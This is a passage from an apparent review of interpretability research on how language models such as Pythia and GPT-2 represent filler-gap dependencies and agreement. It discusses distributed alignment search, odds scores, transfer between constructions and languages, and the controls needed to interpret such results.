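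The researcher learns a separate direction for each layer and position. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) used a model with 12 layers and sentences with 6 positions, which gave 72 directions for each set of training sentences. To test a direction on another construction, the researcher needs to know which position in it corresponds to the training position. Boguraev and colleagues fitted their seven filler-gap constructions to one template, with a slot each for the filler, "the", the noun and the verb. They skipped words without a counterpart elsewhere, such as "did" in a main-clause question. Languages are harder to align. German and Dutch put embedded verbs at the end of the clause, so Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues left them out of their analysis of the verb position in filler-gap sentences.

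### The odds score

Most of these studies measure an intervention with the *odds score* that Arora and colleagues introduced. Take the base sentence "I know that the man liked" and the source sentence "I know who the man liked". The base label is the word expected after the base sentence, here "him". The source label is what should follow the source sentence, here a full stop. The model always processes the base sentence, once normally and once with the intervention. The score is the natural logarithm of a product:

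ln [ p(base label) / p(source label) before × p(source label) / p(base label) after ]

If the intervention has no effect, the two ratios cancel and the score is ln 1 = 0. Suppose "him" is 20 times as likely as the full stop before the intervention, and the full stop is 4 times as likely as "him" afterward. The score is then ln(20 × 4) = ln 80 ≈ 4.38.

Now suppose the researcher applies the direction she learned from questions like these to a cleft. Her base sentence is "It was clear that the man liked" and her source sentence is "It was the boy that the man liked". "Him" again starts out 20 times as likely as the full stop, but it is still 4 times as likely after the intervention. The product is 20 × 1/4 = 5, and the score is ln 5 = 1.61. "Him" therefore remains the more likely continuation, even though the score is 37% of the effect within questions, which could suggest substantial transfer.

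The preferred word changes here only if the score exceeds ln 20, which is about 3. If "him" had started out only 3 times likelier, the threshold would have been ln 3 = 1.10, and a score of 1.61 would have been enough. An intervention with the same score can therefore change the preferred word in one construction but not in another, so it also helps to report how often the preferred word changes. Averaging can also mislead. If an intervention had its full effect of 4.38 in half the clefts and no effect in the others, the average would be 2.19, the same as if it had half its effect in every cleft.

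Desai and Nair's rough guide, based on Arora and colleagues' results, treats scores near 0 as little or no effect, 3 to 6 as emerging to moderate, and above 8 as strong. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of 3 means the intervention multiplied the relative odds of the two words by about 20, and a score of 8 means it multiplied them by almost 3,000.

The percentage of transfer also depends on the scale. For a single pair of sentences, the odds score equals ln(1 + natural indirect effect). The two interventions above would have natural indirect effects of 79 and 4, so transfer would be 5% on that scale instead of 37%. The logarithmic scale seems better for averages, because a few sentences with enormous ratios can dominate an average of ratios. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's logit differences are already on this scale, because the difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the ratio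 of their probabilities. There is no reason to think that 37% transfer on either scale means the two constructions share 37% of a mechanism.

Negative polarity items need a different score. After "No student has liked", both "any" and "some" are acceptable, so comparing the two words would mix the effect of licensing "any" with how common "some" is in general. Kumon and Yanaka compare the probability of "any" in the licensed sentence with its probability in the unlicensed one, before and after patching each sentence with activations from the other. They prove that on filler-gap sentences, where each pair appears in both directions, their score has the same average as the original score. This does not hold for negative polarity items, so the scores for the two phenomena should not be compared directly.

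### Reducing many scores to one

An experiment with a direction for each layer and position produces a large grid of odds scores, and researchers make several choices to reduce it to a few numbers.

The first is to take the highest score over all layers at each position. This makes sense because the relevant information is mostly at the filler or the subject in early layers and at the last word in later layers. Averaging over layers would penalise a signal for being in only a few of them. Boguraev and colleagues add that they want to locate a feature, so the best layer is the one of interest.

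The maximum can combine results from different layers, however. Suppose a direction learned at layer 5 scores 6 on construction A and 1 on construction B, while one learned at layer 20 scores 4 on both. The maximum is 6 for A and 4 for B, which gives a transfer of 67%, although transfer is 17% at layer 5 and 100% at layer 20. If layer 20 is close to the output, transfer there is weak evidence of a common cause. It would be safer to choose the layer using A alone, then report the score on B at that layer.

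Taking the maximum also turns noise into a positive score. If an intervention had no effect at any of 12 layers, and the 12 scores varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the highest would be about 1.6 on average. Comparisons with controls are still fair if the controls are scored the same way. Scores from different studies may not be comparable, because Arora and colleagues instead take the highest score over positions within each layer, then average over layers, to reward methods that can find the feature at every depth.

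Boguraev and colleagues then normalise the score on the new construction by dividing it by the average score on the constructions used to train the direction. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues likewise divide by the score within the training language. This sets performance within the training constructions or language to 1, so a result of 0.37 means 37% of that performance.

Normalisation hides the size of the raw effect. In Boguraev and colleagues' regressions, the average raw score was about 1.9 at the noun and 9.1 at the verb, so a normalised score of 0.5 could mean a small effect at one position and a large one at another. Normalisation also affects controls, since a raw score of 0.4 would be about a fifth of the noun's average but less than a twentieth of the verb's.

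Measured transfer also depends on which within-construction score is the denominator. Desai and Nair report raw scores, which show how much this choice can matter. After their model trained on 100 million tokens, a direction learned from questions scored 10.56 on questions and 6.21 on topicalization, while one learned from topicalization scored 9.79 on topicalization and 7.82 on questions.

| Transfer | Divided by the score within the training construction | Divided by the score within the test construction |
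|---|---|---|
| Questions to topicalization | 59% | 63% |
| Topicalization to questions | 80% | 74% |

At this stage of training, transfer is stronger from topicalization to questions than the reverse with either denominator, but the gap is 21 percentage points with one and 11 with the other. Dividing by the training construction's score measures how well a direction keeps its strength when it moves. Dividing by the test construction's score measures how close it comes to the best direction found there, which seems more relevant to whether A and B have a common cause. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues similarly note that high scores within each language may have lowered their normalised filler-gap scores and hidden differences between groups of languages.

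Researchers also choose which sentences to train on. Boguraev and colleagues trained some directions on a single construction and others on all constructions but one, then tested the second group on the construction they had left out. Kumon and Yanaka used this leave-one-out design to compare patching with DAS.

Training on several constructions can help isolate what they have in common. In pairs of embedded questions, a filler is present whenever "who" or "what" is present, so DAS can learn a direction that mixes the two. Adding topicalized sentences, which have fillers without question words, makes such a mixture less useful. But success on a construction left out of training shows only that some direction works for all of the constructions, and the model might rely mostly on other directions in each one.

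The leave-one-out result also does not show which training constructions produced the transfer. If the researcher leaves out questions after "know", she still trains on questions after "wonder" and main-clause questions. Grammar B also predicts transfer among questions, so she needs the single-construction results to see whether training on relative clauses or clefts alone would have been enough.

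### Reusing a direction or inserting a value

"Transferring a mechanism from A to B" can describe two different experiments. In *direction reuse*, the researcher learns a direction from pairs in A, then swaps values along it between a base and a source sentence that both come from B. In *value insertion*, the source sentence comes from A and the base sentence from B, so the researcher inserts an activation from one construction into the processing of another.

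Suppose that the value along some direction is 3 in questions with a filler and 1 in questions without one, and that later layers predict a gap when the value is high. Suppose that clefts use the same direction with the values reversed, so that later layers predict a gap when the value is low. Direction reuse would work perfectly on clefts, because replacing the value in a cleft without a filler with the value from a cleft with one changes 3 to 1, and the model then predicts a gap. Value insertion would fail, because a question with a filler would supply the value 3, which in a cleft means that there is no filler. So direction reuse shows that both constructions use the same direction, but not that the same value means the same thing in both.

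Value insertion is also less demanding because B only has to read the signal, whose value comes from A. Direction reuse can succeed only if B both writes and reads the signal, meaning that B's own sentences differ along the direction and B's later computation depends on it. Running both tests could show whether the constructions use the same code and whether B produces the signal itself. The labels for value insertion need some care. If the source is a relative clause, "The boy who the man liked", the next word might be "was". In an embedded question the same gap leads to a full stop, so the full stop is the label to score.

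Boguraev and colleagues test direction reuse, although the opening figure of their paper shows value insertion, with an activation from a cleft going into an embedded question. They train the directions, then measure the average score on sentences sampled from the templates of each construction. None of the studies here describes carrying out value insertion in the strict sense.

| Study | Candidate | Comparison between constructions or languages |
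|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | 30 neurons with the largest indirect effects | Overlap |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | 1% of units with the largest t-statistics | Overlap |
| Kumon and Yanaka | Attention heads and other components | Similarity of score patterns, plus direction reuse with DAS |
| Ferrando and Costa-jussà | One attention head and a direction in its output | Separate searches, then adding the English direction in Spanish |
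| Boguraev and colleagues | One direction per layer and position | Direction reuse |
| Desai and Nair | One direction per layer and position | Direction reuse |
| Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues | One direction per layer and position | Direction reuse |

Ferrando and Costa-jussà came closest to value insertion. They took the outputs of their layer 13 head on English sentences and found that the direction of greatest variation separated singular from plural subjects. They then *steered* the model on Spanish sentences by adding a multiple of that direction to the head's output when the subject was singular and subtracting it when the subject was plural. Adding the direction made the model prefer plural Spanish verbs, and subtracting it made the model prefer singular ones. This is evidence that number has the same sign in both languages, and direction reuse could not have provided that evidence.

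Steering has no source sentence, so the researcher chooses how strongly to change the model's activations. Ferrando and Costa-jussà chose the strength on a separate validation set, so the change could be larger than any that a real Spanish sentence would produce. The result therefore does not show that plural subjects in English and Spanish give the head the same value. They also found that the model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same, which makes it less likely that steering simply disrupted the model.

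## Checking that a transfer result means what it seems to

Suppose a researcher learns a direction from embedded questions, applies it to clefts, and gets a high odds score. A single state in the model might cause its behavior on both constructions. But the direction might also just make a full stop more likely, or work only with the few verbs in her templates. To find out, she needs controls, which are extra tests where a common cause and these other explanations predict different scores.

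### Directions that only raise an output word

A full stop signals the gap in four of the seven filler-gap constructions that Boguraev and colleagues tested: both kinds of embedded question, clefts and topicalization. A direction that only raised the probability of a full stop would transfer perfectly among these four. A direction that only lowered the probability of "him" could transfer among all the questions and relative clauses, because "him" is the alternative in each. Embedded questions and pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was my brother") have no output word in common, since the choice in a pseudo-cleft is between "was" and "it". Transfer between those two is therefore better evidence of a common cause than transfer between questions and clefts, even if the score is lower.

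Boguraev and colleagues' control for output words uses the choice between a full stop and "him" after "some man ran" and "some man liked". This control only works at the verb. Earlier in the sentence, the two versions differ in ways that don't affect the ending, such as "Last night" and "Yesterday". Swapping values between them at those positions should give a score near zero whatever the direction does, so a low control score there isn't evidence against the output-word explanation.

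Their agreement control doesn't address output words either, because making a full stop more likely doesn't affect the choice between "is" and "are". The control is meant to detect a direction that carries earlier information in general.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues added a random-label control, which keeps the sentence but scores two arbitrary words. After "The man near the cabinet", for example, they compare "dog" with "give" instead of "is" with "are". Changing the subject's number should not shift the odds between "dog" and "give". If it does, the intervention is probably disturbing the model's predictions in general. But a direction that only raises the probability of "are" would also pass this control, because it would not change the odds between "dog" and "give". To detect this, the researcher has to score grammatical words that were not used to train the direction, such as "has"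 and "have".

### Directions fitted to a narrow vocabulary

DAS can adjust every coordinate of a direction, often thousands of numbers, and researchers usually train it on a few hundred short sentences from a template. The resulting direction may therefore depend on the words in those sentences.

Kumon and Yanaka tested this by running DAS and activation patching on the same data. From a vocabulary of 4,275 words, they generated 200 training pairs per construction and two test sets of 50 pairs each, then doubled every set by swapping base and source. One test set used the training vocabulary and template, and the other used entirely different words and a new template. They trained DAS on Pythia 1B with the leave-one-out design.

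Patching scores followed the same pattern across layers in both test sets, but DAS scores were lower on the unseen words and template. DAS also scored below patching on the output of whole attention layers, even with familiar words, and the gap was widest in the early and middle layers. A researcher using DAS would therefore have attributed more of the computation to later layers than one using patching. The two methods agreed best on single attention heads, although DAS still scored lower on unseen material and slightly overstated the role of the later layers. Kumon and Yanaka saw the same trends in the other constructions, and changing the learning rate or the number of training steps made little difference.

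Patching involves no training, which partly explains its stability. Patching shows that the same components matter for new words, but not that a single direction controls the output. The unseen test changed both the words and the template, so either could have caused the drop. Even so, the drop complicates transfer experiments. If a direction learned from questions fails on questions with new verbs, its failure on clefts is no evidence that clefts work differently. If it succeeds on clefts that use the training vocabulary, it may depend on that vocabulary. Researchers need a score for new words within the original construction before they can interpret a score for another construction.

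Boguraev and colleagues had tried something similar by training on sentences with "who" and testing on sentences with "what". Kumon and Yanaka point out that some output words were the same in both sets, so the test sentences were not strictly new.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues addressed the objection in their study of fifteen languages. They replaced "is" and "are" with "has" and "have", and in filler-gap sentences they replaced "the" and the full stop with "a" and a comma, using equivalents in the other languages. They could not do this for pronoun gender because not every language has a second pair of words to replace "he" and "she". For number agreement, transfer between languages stayed significantly above both the other-phenomenon and the random-label controls. For filler-gap sentences, it stayed above the other-phenomenon control, but it significantly exceeded the random-label control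 only at the verb in three of the four models and at the noun phrase in one.

They attribute the weak filler-gap result to the small number of languages and to high scores within each language, which shrink the normalised transfer, and they may be right. But this test is also weaker than Kumon and Yanaka's, because it changes the output words and keeps the context. The sentences come from the same templates with the same nouns, so a direction fitted to those nouns could still pass. The result is good evidence against the output-word explanation for agreement, but it only partly addresses the worry about vocabulary.

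### Directions that encode translations

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues themselves raise another possible explanation for transfer between languages. Their templates are close translations of one another, so "The men" in English corresponds to "Gli uomini" in Italian. A multilingual model may represent "men" and "uomini" in nearly the same way because they mean the same thing. A direction that distinguishes "man" from "men" would then also distinguish "uomo" from "uomini", even if it had no effect on other plurals.

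They give two reasons to doubt this. Transfer persisted when the output words changed, and it was stronger between languages with similar grammar, which they would not expect from a list of translations. Neither reason seems decisive. The change of output words left "men" and "uomini" in place. They also found that languages with similar grammar tend to share more word pieces and more cognates (related words with a common ancestor), so a direction based on translations might also work best between similar languages. A better control would train on one set of English nouns and test on Italian nouns that translate none of them.

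### Pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can pass all these controls and still change the output through a route the model does not use on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an "interpretability illusion" and illustrates it with a tiny network. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden units (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first is disconnected, meaning that changing it never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would change the output if it were not.

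Suppose a researcher patches from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which ignores the third unit.

- The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5).
- Their positions along the direction are 1/√2 and 5/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
- The intervention adds 4/√2 times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0).
- The new activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

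The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although the intervention did not change the unit that carries the input. The patch took the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit and used it to change the dormant unit.

Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads an unfinished sentence that mentions Mary and John and then has John handing something to someone. It should predict "Mary", and it does so partly by tracking which name came first. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction encoding this position, both in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) of layer 8 and in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the two names are equally likely on average, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong one.

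| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction held up under both checks. The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the part that doesn't affect the MLP's output was removed, and patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. There was even a direction with a stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, and that direction can't reflect anything the MLP learned.

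Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that good directions also fail the test of removing the disconnected part. In the tiny network, patching the third unit alone gives 5, as it should. Removing the part of that direction that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along what remains gives only 1.8. They explain that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a direction with a disconnected part is not suspicious.

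The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and they expect the rescaling to strengthen their objection. The rescaled vector moves the output to 5, but the rescaled remainder of the illusory direction does too. The test therefore cannot distinguish a good direction from a bad one in this network.

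Wu and colleagues also disputed the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction made the model predict the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they counted as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that removes almost half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the prediction. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues had learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that a direction learned this way overfits, and that DAS needs many training examples and a separate test set.

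The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both found the position signal in the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues' direction changed 70% of predictions, and both got about 4% in the MLP. The strongest evidence for the illusion is the bottom row of the table, which Wu and colleagues' geometric argument doesn't address. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two subspaces whose effects cancel, but they think this unlikely, partly because the random MLP gave the same result. Most DAS studies of grammar use the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend as less prone to the illusion. They also recommend further checks, such as finding which attention heads write to the direction and which read from it.

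### What later work added

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a researcher who may use any nonlinear map to choose what to swap can match any network to any algorithm, and it shows such matches in networks that cannot do the task. DAS avoids this extreme because it considers only linear directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that patching and DAS commonly push activations outside the range that real inputs produce, and distinguishes harmless cases from "pernicious" ones that activate hidden pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) establishes which interventions are pernicious in known cases, then scores detection methods against them.

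*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that limiting the search to straight directions is not enough to prevent misleading results. The paper starts with a model that handles verb number correctly and adds one neuron, which is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. But intervening along a direction halfway between this neuron and the model's number direction turns a difference in gender into a change in number. Swapping the value along that direction from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" could then make the model predict "are", as if it chose verbs by gender.

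Makelov and colleagues' illusion requires a dormant direction, but here the model uses the number direction all the time. Sutter and colleagues found real cases of such "parasite features" in trained models, for agreement and for adding two-digit numbers, using linear maps slightly more flexible than standard DAS. They conclude that a high success rate under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful.

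A parasite feature could also transfer. Suppose a direction combined an unused record of question words with something that ends clauses. It would work in every construction whose pairs differ in a question word, even if the model handled each construction separately. The random-label and agreement controls would probably miss it, because the direction would have no effect on "dog" or "give" and agreement pairs don't differ in question words. A better control is to train a new direction with DAS on a rule that the model doesn't follow, such as feminine subjects taking plural verbs, and test it on new words. The existing random-label control only tests a finished direction on arbitrary words. If the false rule scores almost as well as the true one, the score for the true rule is weak evidence.

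Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare patching each learned direction with patching the whole activation at the same place, which involves no learning. On Arora and colleagues' CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as the whole-activation patch. A part can score higher than the whole because other parts can have negative effects. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction contributes 6 and the whole gives only 2, the rest contributes about −4. A large score can therefore mean that DAS found a direction whose effect the rest of the activation normally cancels.

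DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective always rewards a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect that the source sentence would have, and most of the excess disappeared. Inside the network, ordinary DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at most sites, including some where the whole-activation patch had no significant effect.

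An inflated score in one construction can make transfer look weaker than it is. Suppose a direction scores 6 in construction A and 3 in construction B, while patching the whole activation scores 3 in both. The usual normalisation gives 50% transfer because the score in A is inflated, even though the direction has the same effect in B as patching the whole activation. This comparison needs care, because information can sit at several positions at once. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, patching either of two important words moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, so a weak effect from patching one position does not prove that the position is irrelevant.

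### Common causes that a test can miss

A low transfer score can also mislead, for example when the positions in two sentences do not correspond. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues' English filler-gap sentences end with the verb, as in "I know what she saw". Their German ones stop after the subject, as in "Ich weiß, was sie", because the model has to predict the verb, which comes next. A researcher who matched positions by counting words would compare different parts of the sentence and might mistake a difference in word order for a difference in mechanism.

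Tokenization causes similar problems. French contracts "que" and "il" to "qu'il", which can be a single token where English has two. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues tested the interventions for both positions at that token. When a phrase had several tokens, they pooled its activations, which might weaken a signal carried by only one token. The output words need checking too. In their Japanese templates, the words for "he" and "she" begin with the same character. If a tokenizer split the longer word after that character, both words would start with the same token, and a score based on that token could not detect a change of gender.

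The model must also be able to do the target task. Like Evans's speaker who fails on *Fb*, a model that fails in a second language may have a gap in that language alone. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues checked that the model gave each ending a higher probability after its own sentence than after the other sentence in the pair. Their models reached at least 90% accuracy on 115 of 128 combinations of model, language and phenomenon, and only one, the smallest Llama model on Bulgarian agreement, fell below 80%. They also trained only on sentences that the model handled correctly. Reliability still varies between languages, so it helps to learn a direction in the target language as well, to show how high a score there can go.

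A transfer test can also fail because it searches too few components. When Wu and colleagues looked for the name-position signal in GPT-2, no single attention head in the relevant layer had any success, and the two most important heads together reached less than 20%. The signal was spread over the layer's heads, so a transfer test on one head would have missed it. Makelov and colleagues mention another possibility, reported in earlier work, that normally inactive components take over when a researcher disturbs the usual ones. The output then barely changes even though the patched component normally matters.

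Finally, two languages may divide a feature differently. English number has only singular and plural, while Arabic also has a dual. A direction learned from English pairs only has to separate singular from plural, so it may place the Arabic dual anywhere along it. An average over all Arabic pairs could then look like partial transfer. Scoring singular-plural and singular-dual pairs separately would show whether the dual is responsible. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues note that DAS might reflect such a disruption without showing that the dual caused it.

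### Controls for a convincing study

A researcher who wants to claim a common cause should do the following, roughly in this order:

1. Check that the model can do the task in every construction or language, and that positions, tokens and feature values correspond.
2. Learn a direction within the target too, to see how high a score is possible there.
3. Test each direction on unseen words and a new template in its own construction before testing transfer.
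4. Test transfer with new output words, and between languages with nouns that are not translations of the training nouns.
5. Score the direction on random labels, on another phenomenon, and on a case where the same output choice has a different cause.
6. Patch the whole activation at the same site and report its effect beside that of the learned direction.
7. Train a direction on a false rule, and compare its score with that of the true rule.
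8. Identify the components that write to the direction and those that read from it.

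## Filler-gap constructions and negative polarity items in English

Early attempts to find one filler-gap rule in neural networks gave mixed results. In *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, Howitt and colleagues (2024) controlled a network's training data and then tested it on several constructions. The network distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but it relied on superficial properties of its input instead of a generalization shared by the constructions. The researchers used an LSTM, an older design than the transformer, and evaluated only its outputs.

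Boguraev and colleagues studied the internal workings of Pythia, a family of transformer language models with public training data, in versions with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Most of their results are for the smallest version, and the two larger ones behaved similarly.

### Transfer across seven constructions

Boguraev and colleagues wrote four templates for each of their seven constructions, varying whether the filler was a person or a thing ("who the man liked", "what the man built") and whether the sentence had one clause or two ("who the nurse said that the man liked"). They trained each direction on 200 sentences plus their paired counterparts, then scored it on 400 sentences from every construction.

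Directions trained on six constructions scored significantly higher on the seventh than on either of two controls, which were subject-verb agreement and the choice between a full stop and "him" after verbs like "ran" and "liked". This was true at every position in one-clause sentences and at nearly every position in two-clause sentences.

The amount of transfer depends on which word the researcher intervenes on. The table shows the average odds scores that their regression implies for the smallest model. "Same animacy" means that the training and test fillers were both people or both things.

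| Position | Trained construction, same animacy | New construction, same animacy | Trained construction, different animacy | New construction, different animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler ("who") | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| "the" | 3.97 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 1.83 |
| Noun ("man") | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| Verb ("liked") | 11.55 | 10.83 | 7.09 | 6.77 |

An intervention at the verb keeps 94% of its score when transferred to a new construction. This is the highest figure in the table, but it is weak evidence of a common cause because the verb is the last word before the prediction and a full stop marks the gap in four of the constructions.

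The noun is a better place to look because both sentences in a pair have the same words there, so any difference between their activations at "man" must come from the earlier filler. In a construction not used in training, the swap at the noun keeps 65% of its score and still multiplies the relative odds of the two endings by about 7. This is moderate evidence that a signal like "a filler still needs a gap" takes the same form in several constructions.

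Animacy complicates the evidence for a common cause. Changing the filler from a person to a thing reduces transfer more than changing the construction does at every position except "the", where the two reductions are about the same. A filler-gap rule should apply equally to people and things. Boguraev and colleagues compare the effect to the "lexical boost" in psychology, where people more readily reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered if some of the words repeat.

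The wording of the templates may explain this pattern. Changing the animacy also changes "who" to "what", "liked" to "built" and the alternative ending from "him" to "it". A direction that worked partly by making "him" less likely would lose that part of its effect when the alternative is "it". A model with partly separate states for people and things would also produce this pattern, and no grammar in the debate divides the rule by animacy.

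### Sources and sinks

Embedded questions and relative clauses received less transfer than the other constructions when Boguraev and colleagues left them out of training. To see why, they trained directions on one construction at a time and drew a network with an arrow from each construction to every other, weighted by the strength of transfer. They counted the arrows leaving and entering each construction as they gradually raised the minimum strength for an arrow to be included. A construction with many strong outgoing arrows is a *source*, and one with many strong incoming arrows is a *sink*.

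They compared these counts with how often each construction appears in 16,622 sentences from the web. Rare constructions tended to be sinks, and frequent ones tended less strongly to be sources. They suggest that a model sees frequent constructions often enough to develop robust mechanisms for them, and that it reuses those mechanisms for rare constructions.

There were two exceptions. Topicalization is rare but received little transfer, and relative clauses are the most frequent construction but passed little on. Boguraev and colleagues explain both by dissimilarity, using four features:

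| Construction | Count | Type of filler | Embedded under | Auxiliary before subject | Fronted for discourse reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | 504 | wh-word | Noun phrase | No | No |
| Embedded question (both kinds) | 308 | wh-word | Verb phrase | No | No |
| Main-clause question | 82 | wh-word | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Cleft | 20 | None visible | Verb phrase | No | Yes |
| Pseudo-cleft | 6 | wh-word | Nothing | No | Yes |
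| Topicalization | 6 | Phrase | Nothing | No | Yes |

At the word "the", pairs of constructions scored about 2.1 higher when they had the same type of filler, and about 2.1 higher when they were embedded under the same kind of phrase. At the verb, pairs with the same kind of embedding scored about 4.1 higher. But all the constructions embedded under a verb phrase end in a full stop at the gap, so this larger difference may partly reflect the output word.

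The explanation works fairly well for topicalization, the only construction whose filler is an ordinary phrase, but seems weaker for relative clauses. By the coding in the table, relative clauses and embedded questions are equally similar to main-clause questions, pseudo-clefts and topicalization. Embedded questions match clefts on one more feature than relative clauses do. Embedded questions may look like better sources because there are two kinds of them, so each has a very similar construction to transfer to. Output words could also contribute, since the gap in a relative clause is marked by "was", which only pseudo-clefts share.

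The frequency account has another problem. When the researchers left questions after "know" out of the training set, it still contained questions after "wonder", which are almost the same. If frequency had given embedded questions their own mechanism, both kinds should use it, and a direction trained partly on one should work well on the other. Perhaps the direction was a compromise among six constructions and so suited questions poorly.

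### Fillers that wait for a second clause

In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", an extra clause separates the filler "who" from its gap after "liked". Any grammar with a general filler-gap rule applies it here too. Boguraev and colleagues applied directions trained on one-clause sentences to two-clause ones. Transfer scores were above chance at "who", "the" and "nurse", dropped at "said", then rose gradually until transfer was clear again at "liked".

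The success at the first three words was guaranteed because a transformer of this kind processes text from left to right, so its activations for "I know who the nurse" are the same whatever comes next. Transfer there shows that the direction works on another sample of sentence beginnings, but it doesn't show whether the direction works for longer dependencies.

Boguraev and colleagues attribute the drop at "said" to the change of verb, because only some verbs can take a clause and the training sentences did not need such verbs. The drop might also occur because a direction learned at the verb of a one-clause sentence only has to affect the next word, while the scored word in the longer sentence comes several words later. The direction might therefore represent "expect a gap now" instead of "a filler still needs a gap". Neither explanation requires a second mechanism for long sentences, so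 the drop is not good evidence against a common cause.

### Retraining on a single sentence

In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) tested the same sentences in Pythia 1.4B by making five small training updates on one sentence with the wrong ending, such as "I know who the man liked him". They then checked whether the model had also become more likely to make the corresponding mistake in other constructions, such as "Who the man liked it" instead of "Who the man liked was". Their method changes the weights, so it is closer to Davies's test of revision than an interchange intervention is.

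This method also allows a stricter control than DAS does. DAS needs both sentences of a pair for training, but this method needs only the one with the filler, so the other can serve as a comparison. For the pseudo-cleft, the comparison is "That the man liked", scored on the same two endings. Rozner and Shain also made sure that the endings in every test differed from those in the training sentence.

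Compared with an untrained model, the log-odds shifted by 1.55 on other filler-gap sentences and by 0.65 on the matched sentences without a filler. About two-fifths of the apparent transfer was therefore unrelated to fillers. The remaining 0.90 was highly significant, and a shared full stop can't explain it. This remainder is better evidence for a common cause than the high scores at the verb in the DAS experiment.

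After subtracting the comparison sentences, transfer was 0.77 between fillers of different animacy, compared with 1.36 between two fillers denoting people and 1.04 between two denoting things. It was 0.69 between one-clause and two-clause sentences, compared with 1.12 within one-clause sentences and 1.36 within two-clause ones, so some of what the model learned from one sentence carried over across the clause boundary. Topicalization again had the least transfer in both directions.

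The method does not locate the shared state in the network. It also does not distinguish a shared mechanism that writes the state from one that reads it, since the training updates could change any weight.

### Three attention heads

Kumon and Yanaka note that a model could find the filler differently in questions and clefts even if a direction transfers between them, because different attention heads can write similar vectors. They therefore patched each head in Pythia 1B separately for all seven constructions.

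The same three heads stood out each time. Kumon and Yanaka call them 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2, where 7.5 is head 5 of layer 7, counting from zero. Their other measurements suggest that multilayer perceptrons in the early layers process the filler at its own position, and the three heads then copy the result to the last word, where scores in the residual stream rise sharply around layer 7. Multilayer perceptrons in later layers then seem to turn this information into a prediction. The control sentences, which were about capital cities, gave a different pattern.

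The finding was fairly robust. The same heads scored highly on 20 natural sentences with embedded questions, taken from web text. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 also had a few heads that were important for all the constructions, though these heads were in earlier layers in models with more layers.

An attention head with its weights is a standing state in Evans's sense, and here the same few heads contribute to the model's outputs on all seven constructions. That comes closer to his condition than a shared direction does. But patching whole heads does not show whether they write the same signal in each construction. The transferable direction in Pythia 1.4B and the shared heads in Pythia 1B fit together well, but they come from different models, and nobody has traced that direction to the heads that write it.

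### A filler-gap rule or something more general

Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of the three heads by a constant between 0.8 and 1.5 and measured accuracy on BLiMP, the benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. If the heads serve the filler-gap rule, amplifying them should improve accuracy on filler-gap sentences. Accuracy did improve, except where it was already near the maximum and stayed the same. It also improved on sentences with gaps in subject position or after prepositions, which were not among the sentences used to find the heads.

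Accuracy also rose noticeably in several BLiMP categories that do not test the rule, including polarity items, quantifiers, and pronouns like "himself". Subject-verb agreement improved too, but only where a prepositional phrase or relative clause separated the subject from its verb. Results were similar on SyntaxGym, a second grammar benchmark. HANS tests whether a model relies on superficial cues when judging if one sentence follows from another. The same treatment of comparable heads in Gemma 3 1B raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%, a small gain on a test where guessing would give about 50%.

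These heads are too broad by Evans's standard, because they affect many sentences outside the filler-gap rule. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads track hierarchical dependencies in general. The filler-gap rule and long-distance agreement would then both use the same ability, something like linking the current word to an earlier phrase when other material comes between them.

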